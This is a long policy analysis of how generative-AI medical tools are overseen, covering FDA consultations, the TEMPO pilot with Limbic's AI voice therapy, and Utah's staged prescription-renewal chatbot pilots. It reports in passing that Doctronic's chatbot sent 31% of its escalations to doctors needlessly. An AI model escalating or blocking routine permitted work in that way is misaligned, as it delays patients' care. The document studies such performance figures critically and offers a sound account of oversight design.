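In that earlier consultation, patients called for stronger reporting after release, according to MedTech Dive. Such reporting would matter more if the FDA accepted less evidence before release, because it would have to reveal problems that fuller testing might have caught. But harm that nobody notices goes unreported, and a failure rate can't be calculated from reports without figures on use. Reporting would help patients more if makers also had to disclose how many conversations their chatbots handle and how many of those a clinician checks.

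Vaidya reports that clinicians' organisations want the makers to be responsible, and doctors can't inspect a foundation model. But even if the makers bear the legal responsibility, hospitals will have to supply the data on patient outcomes, because companies can't inspect patients' medical records.

In the 2025 consultation, the American Hospital Association took a position close to the FDA's trade. It noted that more than 96% of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which it said limits how many uses a maker can seek approval for at one time. It suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to the industry magazine 24x7. Hospitals would get new tools sooner, but as with the trade in general, a plan is worth little unless the FDA can enforce it.

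Device companies have mostly argued that the FDA already has enough power. The trade association AdvaMed took this view after the first advisory meeting, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). In the 2025 consultation, industry groups again asked the FDA to rely on existing quality-system rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Makers already have to investigate complaints and report injuries, and a second set of rules could duplicate that work. Yet the existing rules did not get the FDA the data it wanted in the Precertification pilot. A company can reasonably defend the existing rules, but not while also asking for a lighter review in exchange for monitoring that those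 rules don't require.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, foundation model developers and health systems. The Chamber supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two reviewers might now place the same chatbot differently. It also fears that if a small change in a product's description moved it across a sharp boundary into a much stricter category, companies would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.

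These two requests conflict because clear criteria create boundaries, while a gradual scale leaves more to each reviewer's judgement. The FDA could ease the conflict by publishing many examples placed along the scale and raising the required evidence in small steps between them.

The Chamber also objects to treating a function as riskier just because a patient uses it. It argues that a tool for collecting questions for a future appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The comparison is fair, because a clinician hears the questions before anyone acts. But it does not support treating a chatbot that people use alone as lower risk, because patients are a much weaker check on its answers than clinicians, as the Oxford trial showed.

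The Chamber has the better argument about the word "competency". It wants the FDA to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent help, under a defined intended use and without implying that a system has general competence. Many of these tasks already appear among the FDA's ten areas, so part of the dispute is about wording. The rest is about what the FDA can infer when a system passes. A doctor who passes her exams has usually also learned to take a history and notice when a patient is confused, but a good exam score gave no assurance that the Oxford models could do the same.

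But accepting the Chamber's argument could burden its members. If passing a test is weak evidence of how a chatbot handles untested tasks, the maker of one that answers any health question would have to test it on far more tasks or block the untested ones.

### Legal authority and timing

On its web page for the paper, the FDA says it is not addressing whether the approaches would need new legal authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's powers extend to devices capable of a doctor's work. The states license doctors, so a test modelled on medical training raises the question of whether the FDA would be licensing a practitioner or clearing a product. A more practical question is whether the agency can demand the monitoring results and act on them, since the trade works only if it can.

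Formal rules could take years. Covington compares the paper with the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, from 2019, which was followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. The agency made decisions before that guidance came out, accepting the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, well before Congress authorised them. It could develop its approach to chatbots in the same way, one application at a time.

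On 3 November 2026, two weeks after comments closed, Reuter (2026) wrote in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency still planned to develop a policy. The FDA is already trying a version of the trade in its TEMPO pilot.

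## The FDA's TEMPO pilot and Limbic's voice therapy

The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot allows selected companies to offer Medicare patients digital devices that the agency has not authorised. In return, the companies collect data on how those patients fare and share it with the FDA. Medicare is the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. The FDA announced the pilot in December 2025 and had chosen four companies by 21 August 2026. One of them, Limbic, offers psychotherapy by telephone from an AI voice agent.

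### From first email to marketing application

A company applies by emailing the FDA a statement of interest, in which it identifies the device, proposes an intended use and asks the agency to state that it does not intend to enforce certain legal requirements. The FDA began accepting statements on 2 January 2026 and started asking some applicants for more information in March.

The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the notice that set up the scheme, lists what the agency would like to see at that stage. An applicant describes its device and quality system, and supplies data showing that the device is "adequately safe", works as designed and could reasonably be expected to help patients. It also submits a plan for limiting risks and monitoring performance, goals for patient outcomes, a statistical plan for analysing those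 outcomes, and a timetable for collecting data and submitting the marketing application. The company also proposes interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress.

The FDA calls this information "helpful" but has not specified how much evidence is enough, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* points out. The standard for showing benefit looks lower than in accelerated approval, where a drug company must at least show an effect on a surrogate endpoint first.

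The agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
- more advanced ones, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease
- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression or anxiety

Each device must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, and the FDA plans to exclude any with a potential for serious risk to patients. The notice limits the number of companies but not the number of patients each may enrol, although the limit on patients matters most in staged certification.

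Manufacturers must also be based in the United States, so that the FDA can inspect them and see their records. MedTech Dive describes Limbic as London-based, but Limbic presumably qualifies through an American company, since the FDA accepts any domestic entity that has a federal tax number and keeps the device's records at a registered US facility.

The FDA uses enforcement discretion for the companies it selects, which means it may decline to enforce the requirements for premarket authorisation, informed consent and ethics committee review, as well as the rules for investigational devices (those still under study). The FDA's web page *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* adds that a company may ask to be excused from some quality-system rules, although participants should generally have a compliant system. *ACCESS Explained*, by the law firm McDermott, notes that the FDA has not suggested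 waiving the duty to report adverse events. If that duty stands, the FDA should not have to wait for a six-monthly report to learn of a serious injury.

The company is then supposed to use its data to apply for ordinary authorisation. The FDA offers "sprint" discussions, lasting perhaps 45 days, to settle specific questions about the application. It warns that the pilot data may not be sufficient and that selection for the pilot does not predict a favourable decision. Until the FDA authorises the device for that use, the company may offer it only within one Medicare programme, so a company that wants a wider market has a good reason to apply.

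### Payment for results

That programme is ACCESS, short for Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions. In July 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began this ten-year test of a new way to pay for chronic care. Care providers receive a regular payment for each patient, and the full amount depends on how many patients improve.

CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* defines improvement in depression and anxiety as a better score on a standard questionnaire, the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7. According to Mondaq, the payment is $90 to $420 per patient per year, depending partly on the condition. CMS withholds half of the payment until the end of the year, and a provider can recover all of that half if at least half of its patients reach their target.

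These rates leave little money for human therapists. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the use of new technology to lower costs was almost "baked into" the rates (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). The rates also limit how much supervision a company can afford. If a clinician costs $100 an hour, the top rate buys about four hours per patient per year, and listening to twelve 20-minute sessions would take all four.

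The other three participants are Dexcom, SonderMind and Cadence. Dexcom's programme combines glucose readings with AI guidance, partly to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that SonderMind has a smartphone app for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, to use alongside therapy or medication. Cadence uses an algorithm to adjust doses of blood pressure medication.

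### Therapy by telephone

Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which patients learn to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The patient talks to the voice agent for 20 minutes at a scheduled time, using any telephone, including a landline. Limbic waives the patient's share of the cost.

The service is for English-speaking people in ACCESS with clinically significant depression or anxiety. It excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts, a psychotic disorder, dementia or an eating disorder, and people over 80 who show signs of frailty. Giese (2026), a partner at Innolitics, argues in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that these exclusions remove the most dangerous cases. He would put Unpacked at the third level of independence in the FDA's discussion paper, where a system acts under a clinician's supervision, and would rate the potential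 harm from errors as limited.

The harm stays limited only while patients don't develop conditions that would have excluded them. Someone who has no suicidal thoughts at enrolment can develop them a month later, so Limbic has to keep checking. The PHQ-9 includes a question about such thoughts, but patients complete it only at intervals. Between questionnaires, safety depends on the software and the clinicians.

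The software surrounds a general-purpose language model with what Limbic calls a cognitive layer. Other programs screen a patient's words for signs of danger before the model receives them. If they find any, they route the patient to a human. Otherwise they infer the patient's state of mind, choose a CBT technique and write tightly constrained instructions for the model. The layer then checks the model's draft reply for safety and clinical sense before the voice agent speaks it.

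Limbic has set up its own medical group, whose licensed clinicians are responsible for the patients. The clinicians review sessions and progress, receive safety alerts in real time, and can adjust the treatment or take over. Limbic has not made public how much of each session they read or hear, or how many patients each clinician supervises.

### What Limbic could show beforehand

Harper said Limbic submitted more than 100 pages to the FDA, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. The agency has not published the submission. The best public evidence is a randomised experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, which Giese describes in detail.

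The researchers recruited 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry, none of whom reported being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one unscripted session with either a human CBT therapist, a language model alone or a language model inside Limbic's layer. Twenty-two CBT-trained clinicians rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, an established measure of a therapist's skill. They did not know who or what had conducted each session.

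Models with the layer averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the models alone, and also outscored the human therapists. About three-quarters of the sessions with the layer scored above the 90th percentile of human sessions. The raters were also more willing to trust the layered system with their own patients.

Limbic announced on Business Wire that the study had demonstrated safe, high-quality AI therapy. The quality result is impressive, although the scale measures skill in CBT and Limbic built the layer around a CBT manual, which may have helped its scores. The study provides much less evidence about safety, because it excluded people who reported a risk of self-harm and no participant had a second session. It also did not measure whether anyone's depression improved.

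In one part of the experiment, the researchers tested four foundation models, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, with and without the layer. The models varied in quality on their own, but their scores converged inside the layer. This is some evidence that Limbic could replace one model with another without much loss of skill. Limbic would still need to check rare failures separately, since two models can have the same average score and fail with different patients.

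The layer's danger detector is less reassuring. It looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.69 on a set of 2,626 messages, some of which Limbic seems to have used for tuning. F1 combines recall, the share of dangerous messages the detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

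Recall, the share of dangerous messages the detector catches, matters most for patient safety, but it cannot be calculated from the F1 score alone. With a score of 0.69, the detector would miss 31% of dangerous messages if precision and recall were equal, and 47% if every alarm were genuine. It could also catch every dangerous message and still score 0.69, but then 47% of its alarms would be false. If the detector misses a message, the patient may still mention the danger again, or a clinician may notice it. The version in Unpacked may also be better.

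Limbic also had data from earlier products. A language model applied the same rating scale to 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users, and clinicians independently scored 128 transcripts. This is an affordable way to watch for a decline in average skill, but it is poorly suited to finding rare dangers. Even if the clinicians had found no serious faults in the 128 transcripts, the true rate could still be more than 2%, by the rule of three.

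### Whether the pilot can show that the therapy works

The FDA's list of participants, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), states that the agency has not yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness for the uses in the pilot. The data that companies collect are supposed to show whether the devices are effective, but questionnaire scores alone may not be enough.

People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some then recover without treatment. If 1,000 people started using Unpacked and 500 reached their target, Limbic would earn its full payment. But if 350 of those 500 would have improved anyway, the therapy helped only 150, and no one could tell that from the scores. Limbic's own medical group would also collect the scores that determine the company's pay.

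A comparison group would separate the two effects. If the true improvement rates were 50% and 35%, a randomised trial with about 170 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Limbic could run one by asking half of its new patients to wait a few months. A trial of this size could finish much sooner than the multi-year trials that supporters of TEMPO object to, arguing that a device would be obsolete by the end.

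CMS already randomly assigns a small share of the people who try to join ACCESS to a control group that cannot enrol for 12 months, so that it can evaluate the payment model. This group could also serve as a comparison for the devices if somebody collected its members' questionnaire scores, although CMS would have to separate the effect of each device from that of ordinary care in ACCESS.

Serious harm is much harder to measure, because the most feared harm from bad therapy, a suicidal crisis, can also result from the illness. Suppose 2% of these patients would have a suicidal crisis within a year anyway, and a fault in the voice agent raises the figure to 3%. Among 1,000 patients, that means 30 crises instead of 20. A clinician reading the records could attribute a few of the extra ten to something the agent said, but most would look like the normal course of depression. Detecting the increase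 by comparing two groups would take about 3,800 patients in each. Clinicians therefore need to read the sessions that preceded every crisis, even if the totals show no clear increase.

### Consent to a device still under study

Doctors learn from routine care all the time. A clinic that counts how many of its patients recovered does not normally ask each of them to join a study. It would learn less if it had to, because patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, and the paperwork can discourage a clinic from checking its treatments at all, which leaves patients no safer.

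This is a good argument when patients would have received the treatment anyway. It does not fit TEMPO well, because without the pilot these patients would not be using an unauthorised device. Without enforcement discretion, a company would ordinarily have to get the device authorised or test it in a study with informed consent and an ethics committee. TEMPO patients also supply evidence for a company's marketing application. They are in much the same position as research participants, and the main reason for research protections applies to them too, because the people treating them also want something from their data.

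CMS does require providers to obtain "enhanced consent", which means telling patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive certain data. It offers optional wording in CMS's *Beneficiary Notices*. Compared with what the FDA's research rules normally require, the wording is thin:

| What patients learn | FDA's usual rules for research | CMS's optional wording |
|---|---|---|
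| Status of the device | That it is under study | That it is in a pilot and the FDA has not evaluated its effectiveness |
| Risks | Those that are reasonably foreseeable | Nothing specific |
| Other treatments | Those that might help | Nothing specific |
| Leaving | Possible at any time | Possible from 90 days after enrolment |

Patients can presumably stop taking the calls at any time, but they would have to wait until the 90 days end before moving to another ACCESS provider for the same condition. They can agree to all this aloud or by accepting terms and conditions. Someone who is depressed and has just heard that Medicare will pay for the therapy could easily assume that someone has shown that it works.

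The FDA has not said whether it waived the consent and ethics rules for Limbic in particular, and Limbic may tell its patients more than CMS suggests. If the FDA did waive the consent rules, this saved little time, because Limbic speaks to every patient by telephone and could explain the risks and alternatives in a few minutes before the first session. Ethics review takes longer, but one committee could review one plan for the whole service. Its members would have no stake in the product and could ask what happens when the danger detector misses something.

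### Who sets the limits

Yesil Science, a company that sells health AI services, published the article *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). It cites unnamed critics who say the companies in the pilot are largely defining their own safety boundaries and contraindications (the conditions that rule a patient out).

The procedure gives them some grounds, since each company proposes its own intended use, risk plan and performance goals. Makers of ordinary devices do this too, but the FDA judged UpDoc, for example, against a legal standard and published a summary of its reasons. For TEMPO, the FDA publishes each device's intended use and contraindications but doesn't explain how it assessed them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tightened a company's proposal or accepted it as written.

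Neither the FDA nor Limbic seems to have answered this complaint directly, though both have defended the pilot in general. When the FDA announced the first participant, Michelle Tarver, the head of its device centre, said the pilot would produce the evidence needed to ensure that these technologies "truly deliver" for patients. The agency said it considers risk, likely benefit and monitoring plans when selecting companies. Harper told Fierce Healthcare that existing rules predate generative AI and that enforcement discretion lets companies use the technology responsibly. In an announcement that City AM carried, he said the shortage of mental health professionals is particularly hard on older adults.

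Limbic's best argument is the shortage of therapists. An older person with depression may have no therapist available, in which case the fair comparison is between Unpacked and no therapy. That can justify offering Unpacked before the evidence is complete, but not keeping the safety limits private.

Limbic's performance goals, the results that would stop the service, and its patients' outcomes are not public. CMS plans to publish results for each ACCESS provider, adjusted for how ill the patients were, so the results for Limbic's medical group may provide the first public figures on Unpacked.

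ArentFox Schiff expects that the FDA could narrow or withdraw its discretion if a safety concern arose or a company missed its milestones. But the notice sets no limit on how long a device can stay in the pilot and no procedure for removing it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*. It also doesn't specify what happens if the data are negative or inconclusive. Drug companies have often been late with their evidence even when they had a deadline. ACCESS runs until June 2036, and no public rule prevents a device from staying in the pilot until then.

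Stopping Unpacked would also be hard in practice. Its clinicians can take over from the voice agent for one patient but not for all patients at once, because the service is meant to give each clinician far more patients than they could treat in person.

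## Utah's staged pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions, is the clearest live test of staged certification so far. The state has published much of the kind of information that the FDA and Limbic have kept private, including its contract with Doctronic. The contract includes the list of drugs and the number of patients whose renewals doctors must check before the chatbot may act alone.

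Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox. If the agency that regulates an industry agrees, the Office can suspend a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, and may extend the suspension. Arizona and Texas also had sandboxes by January 2026, and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's press release announcing the pilot, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy also lists Delaware. According to the firm, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

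### What the chatbot may renew

State officials and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025. The signed text is available as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to treat the chatbot's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely because their names appear on renewals the chatbot handled. Patients keep their right to sue.

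The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". This seems to conflict with the promise to the named doctors, unless the parties have since dropped it.

A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The chatbot compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks how well the drug is working, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take and whether their health has changed. If it finds no problems, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the request to a Doctronic doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to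 a doctor.

Medical Economics (2026) reported a charge of $4 per renewal, which Doctronic attributed partly to the cost of identity checks. The contract required Doctronic to pay for those checks itself.

The original list had 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo, it proposed requiring blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill, and on certain blood thinners, all of which were on the list.

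### Three phases without pass marks

As the chatbot's record grows, doctors check its renewals later and then check fewer of them:

| Phase | Patients covered | Renewals a doctor reviews | Time of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | All | Before the pharmacy receives them |
| Two | Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% | Monthly |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but in the contract the 10% check is in phase three.

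Doctors would learn as much about the chatbot in phase two as in phase one, but they could no longer stop a mistake. If the chatbot renewed a blood thinner for someone with a bleeding ulcer, the patient might take it for days before a doctor reviewed the case. State officials have since written that this review must come soon after the prescription, but the contract sets no deadline.

In phase three, doctors would miss most serious errors. Suppose the chatbot issues 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. That makes ten serious errors a month, and doctors who read a random 5% of renewals would come across one every two months on average.

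The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often the chatbot approves a request and how often doctors agree with it. It doesn't set the agreement rate that the chatbot must reach to advance, or name a result that would send it back to an earlier phase. Doctronic may keep improving the system, and the contract doesn't require it to restart the patient count after a change.

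The Office has wide discretion. It receives monthly reports, can impose further safeguards and may end the agreement at any time for any reason. Few regulators can withdraw a permission so easily. But a pass mark would bind the Office as well as the company, and a fair one would be hardest to set after the results were in and the company was waiting to expand.

The reports must include any harm from a renewal "of which Participant [Doctronic] becomes aware". No one has to call patients to check on them, so Doctronic may never learn that a patient ended up in hospital.

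### The medical board asks for a halt

Doctronic had little evidence about renewals when the pilot started. Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Perrone (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that company scientists wrote the study and nobody independent reviewed it. Urgent care also differs from renewal because the patient has a new complaint, while someone renewing a prescription may feel fine even if their kidneys are failing.

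Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, reviewed the plan in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. She thought it deserved serious analysis and called its safeguards meaningful, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She also noted that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports her concern that patients who renew through a chatbot may miss a check-up, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in.

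The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started, although Doctronic had promised in the contract to share its results with the board. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, because doses, side effects and other medicines change. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

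The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot. They invited the board to examine the data with them.

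The state had the better argument about the immediate danger. The chatbot was not yet renewing prescriptions on its own, so a halt would have protected patients only from doctors who approved its recommendations too readily. This argument stops applying when phase two begins. The officials wrote that the chatbot would first have to show that it was consistently safe, but they did not explain how they would judge that.

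The Office accepted several of the critics' points in its memo of 6 May. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For three blood-thinning drugs, the chatbot would have to ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal, and patients would need to see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year. The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company said it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot.

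Medical records were a harder problem. Surescripts shows that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not that a kidney test came back abnormal or that a hospital doctor told the patient to stop taking it. The Office considered requiring either access to a patient's records or a free video appointment, but decided that Doctronic should only recommend these options and record why patients declined.

The Office's best reason was access. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some of them would have no records to retrieve. A patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The Office also noted that Utah pharmacists can already supply up to 30 days of some medicines, or the quantity last dispensed, without a doctor's approval. It conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist sees the customer and may know their history. The chatbot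 also renews treatment for long-term illness, where changes over time matter most.

Another of the Office's reasons was that doctors were reviewing every renewal. That reason also no longer applies in phase two, so the Office should reconsider whether to make records compulsory before it lets the chatbot act alone. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the Office on 13 May that renewals can't safely be treated as low-risk paperwork. The American College of Physicians objected to any plan for an AI system to approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

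### The first five months of data

In May, the state released results from the pilot's first five months. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed that 9%, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by either doctor to 97%. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

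Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the results would look roughly like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Chatbot recommended renewal, first doctor approved | 164 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 11 |
| Neither doctor approved | 5 |
| Chatbot escalated, doctor thought it appropriate | 48 |
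| Chatbot escalated, doctor thought it overcautious | 22 |

With those numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the first doctors' agreement would run from about 86% to 94%. A smaller sample would widen the interval.

The 97% figure is the more flattering one because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubted, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The first doctors doubted 9% of the chatbot's recommendations, and the second doctors approved about two-thirds of those, or 6% of the total. If the doctors were interchangeable and judged independently, second doctors reviewing the approved cases would have doubted another 6% of the total, and both doctors would have approved only about 85% of the recommendations.

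On the same assumptions, two doctors would agree in about 88% of cases. That fits a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the chatbot as often as with one another. The result counts in Doctronic's favour because it suggests that the chatbot judges a file much as the company's doctors do.

But the reviewers based their judgments on the information the chatbot had gathered. If a new diagnosis made a renewal unsafe, but the patient forgot to mention it and the chatbot's questions didn't cover it, the doctor wouldn't know about it either and would agree with the chatbot to renew. In the Oxford trial, people often left out information a model needed. To find such errors, someone would have to compare a sample of renewals with full medical records or call the patients afterwards.

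The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which chose and paid them and needs good results to reach phase two. They may have been scrupulous, but they could see the chatbot's recommendation before making their own. A fairer test would give independent doctors the same cases without the recommendation, mixed with some the state knows to be unsafe.

Agreement with doctors is not a direct measure of safety, because a request for one more blood test and the discovery of a dangerous drug interaction each count as one disagreement. The state did look at severity. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had notified the state of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test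 had found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker might exploit, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%, or 120 serious errors a month in a service that handles 10,000 renewals a month. If phase two also had no serious errors, the upper bound after 1,250 patients with one renewal each would fall to 0.24%, or 24 errors a month.

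Doctronic would save money by reducing overcautious escalations, although the Office maintains that its agreements give companies nothing to gain from escalating less. Escalated patients can get a free video visit that the company normally sells for $39. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Patients would then get their medicine sooner, but the state has made clear that it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

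Tuning would also make the existing data less useful. The new version would approve borderline cases that the old version had sent to a doctor, and the old version's 91% agreement rate doesn't measure how well the new one handles them. Doctors should review those approvals before they reach a pharmacy, even if the rest of the service has moved to phase two.

### Whether phase two has begun

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. By then the Office had formed a joint working group with the medical board and begun the independent review that Mello had found missing. No findings from the review appear to be public. In July, Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon and planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year.

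The Office has since made it harder for the pilot to advance. According to its FAQ, the whole pilot could previously advance after 250 prescriptions. The contract instead counted patients, some of whom renew several drugs. Now each group of medications advances separately, once the chatbot has handled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the change. The Office also removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

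The new rule is a considerable improvement. Only five of the original 192 drugs were in the class for blood thinners and related medicines. If patients had requested every drug equally often, the first 250 renewals would have included six or seven from that class, and the chatbot could have begun renewing blood thinners on its own with almost no evidence. With 250 clean cases in the group, the 1.2% bound would at least apply to those drugs.

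This approach takes time. If blood thinners made up 3% of renewals, Doctronic would need more than 8,000 renewals overall to collect 250 for blood thinners. Grouping drugs can also make one dangerous drug easy to miss among many safe ones. Flecainide was in a class with about 40 other heart and circulation drugs, so that class could have reached 250 renewals without a single flecainide case.

In late November 2026, the FAQ still explained how a group would qualify for phase two but did not report that any had qualified. It listed October 2026 as the end of the pilot's term and stated that the Office would decide on any continuation, but it announced no decision. The contract allows a single extension of up to a year, while the FAQ now mentions two extensions. If Utah has extended the pilot, it should publish the results that justified the extension, just as it published results for the first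 five months.

The FDA has not provided the missing oversight. Doctronic's executives regard the chatbot as practising medicine, which the states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The contract waives only state rules and makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. An FDA spokesperson said the agency was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Perrone describes the agency's approach as hands-off.

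In TEMPO, the FDA names the companies that receive enforcement discretion and expects data from them. It does not appear to have made such an arrangement with Doctronic, which leaves a small state office to oversee the system. Once it renewed prescriptions on its own, the system would be at the highest level of independence in the FDA's discussion paper.

### Legion Health and the newer pilots

Utah's second renewal pilot, in which Legion Health's chatbot renews some psychiatric medicines, does have pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the chatbot must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Doctors review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives anything, and more than 98% of the chatbot's decisions must match theirs. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and more than 99% must match.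 Monthly sampling follows.

Doctronic's early results would fall short of Legion's first threshold whether the state used the 91% or the 97% figure, provided it measured agreement the same way for both companies. Doctronic's chatbot isn't necessarily worse, since it handles far more kinds of drug. A fixed threshold for Doctronic would let the public tell whether its chatbot had qualified for the next stage.

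Legion's thresholds are less exact than they look. The chatbot passes the first stage if it has at most four disagreements in 250 cases, but a chatbot with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass about one time in eight. Urgent cases could also be delayed. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, which could mean three working days. That is far too long for a suicidal patient to wait, so the immediate handover has to work every time.

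In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The expansion includes outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). The state had about 40 other proposals to consider when it addressed the medical board.

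The acne pilot allows Nolla Health's system to start treatment, which Doctronic's system may not do. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The system may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and only to adults without severe acne. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. According to the Office's FAQ, two independent doctors approve every prescription in the first stage. A severe adverse event at any later stage returns the system to full review by doctors. This automatic return to full review is one of the most useful ideas in the dynamic assurance proposals, but Doctronic's original contract lacks it.

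To leave the first stage, Nolla's system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should block a prescription. Counting missed hard stops measures safety better than agreement alone, because it separates dangerous errors from differences of opinion. But the strength of this evidence depends on how many patients have a hard stop. If only 15 of the first 300 patients have one and the system catches them all, it could still miss as many as 18% of hard stops in wider use. Trained testers posing as patients could supply several hundred more cases with hard stops before the system prescribes alone.

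## Monitoring every conversation of a Parkinson's disease chatbot

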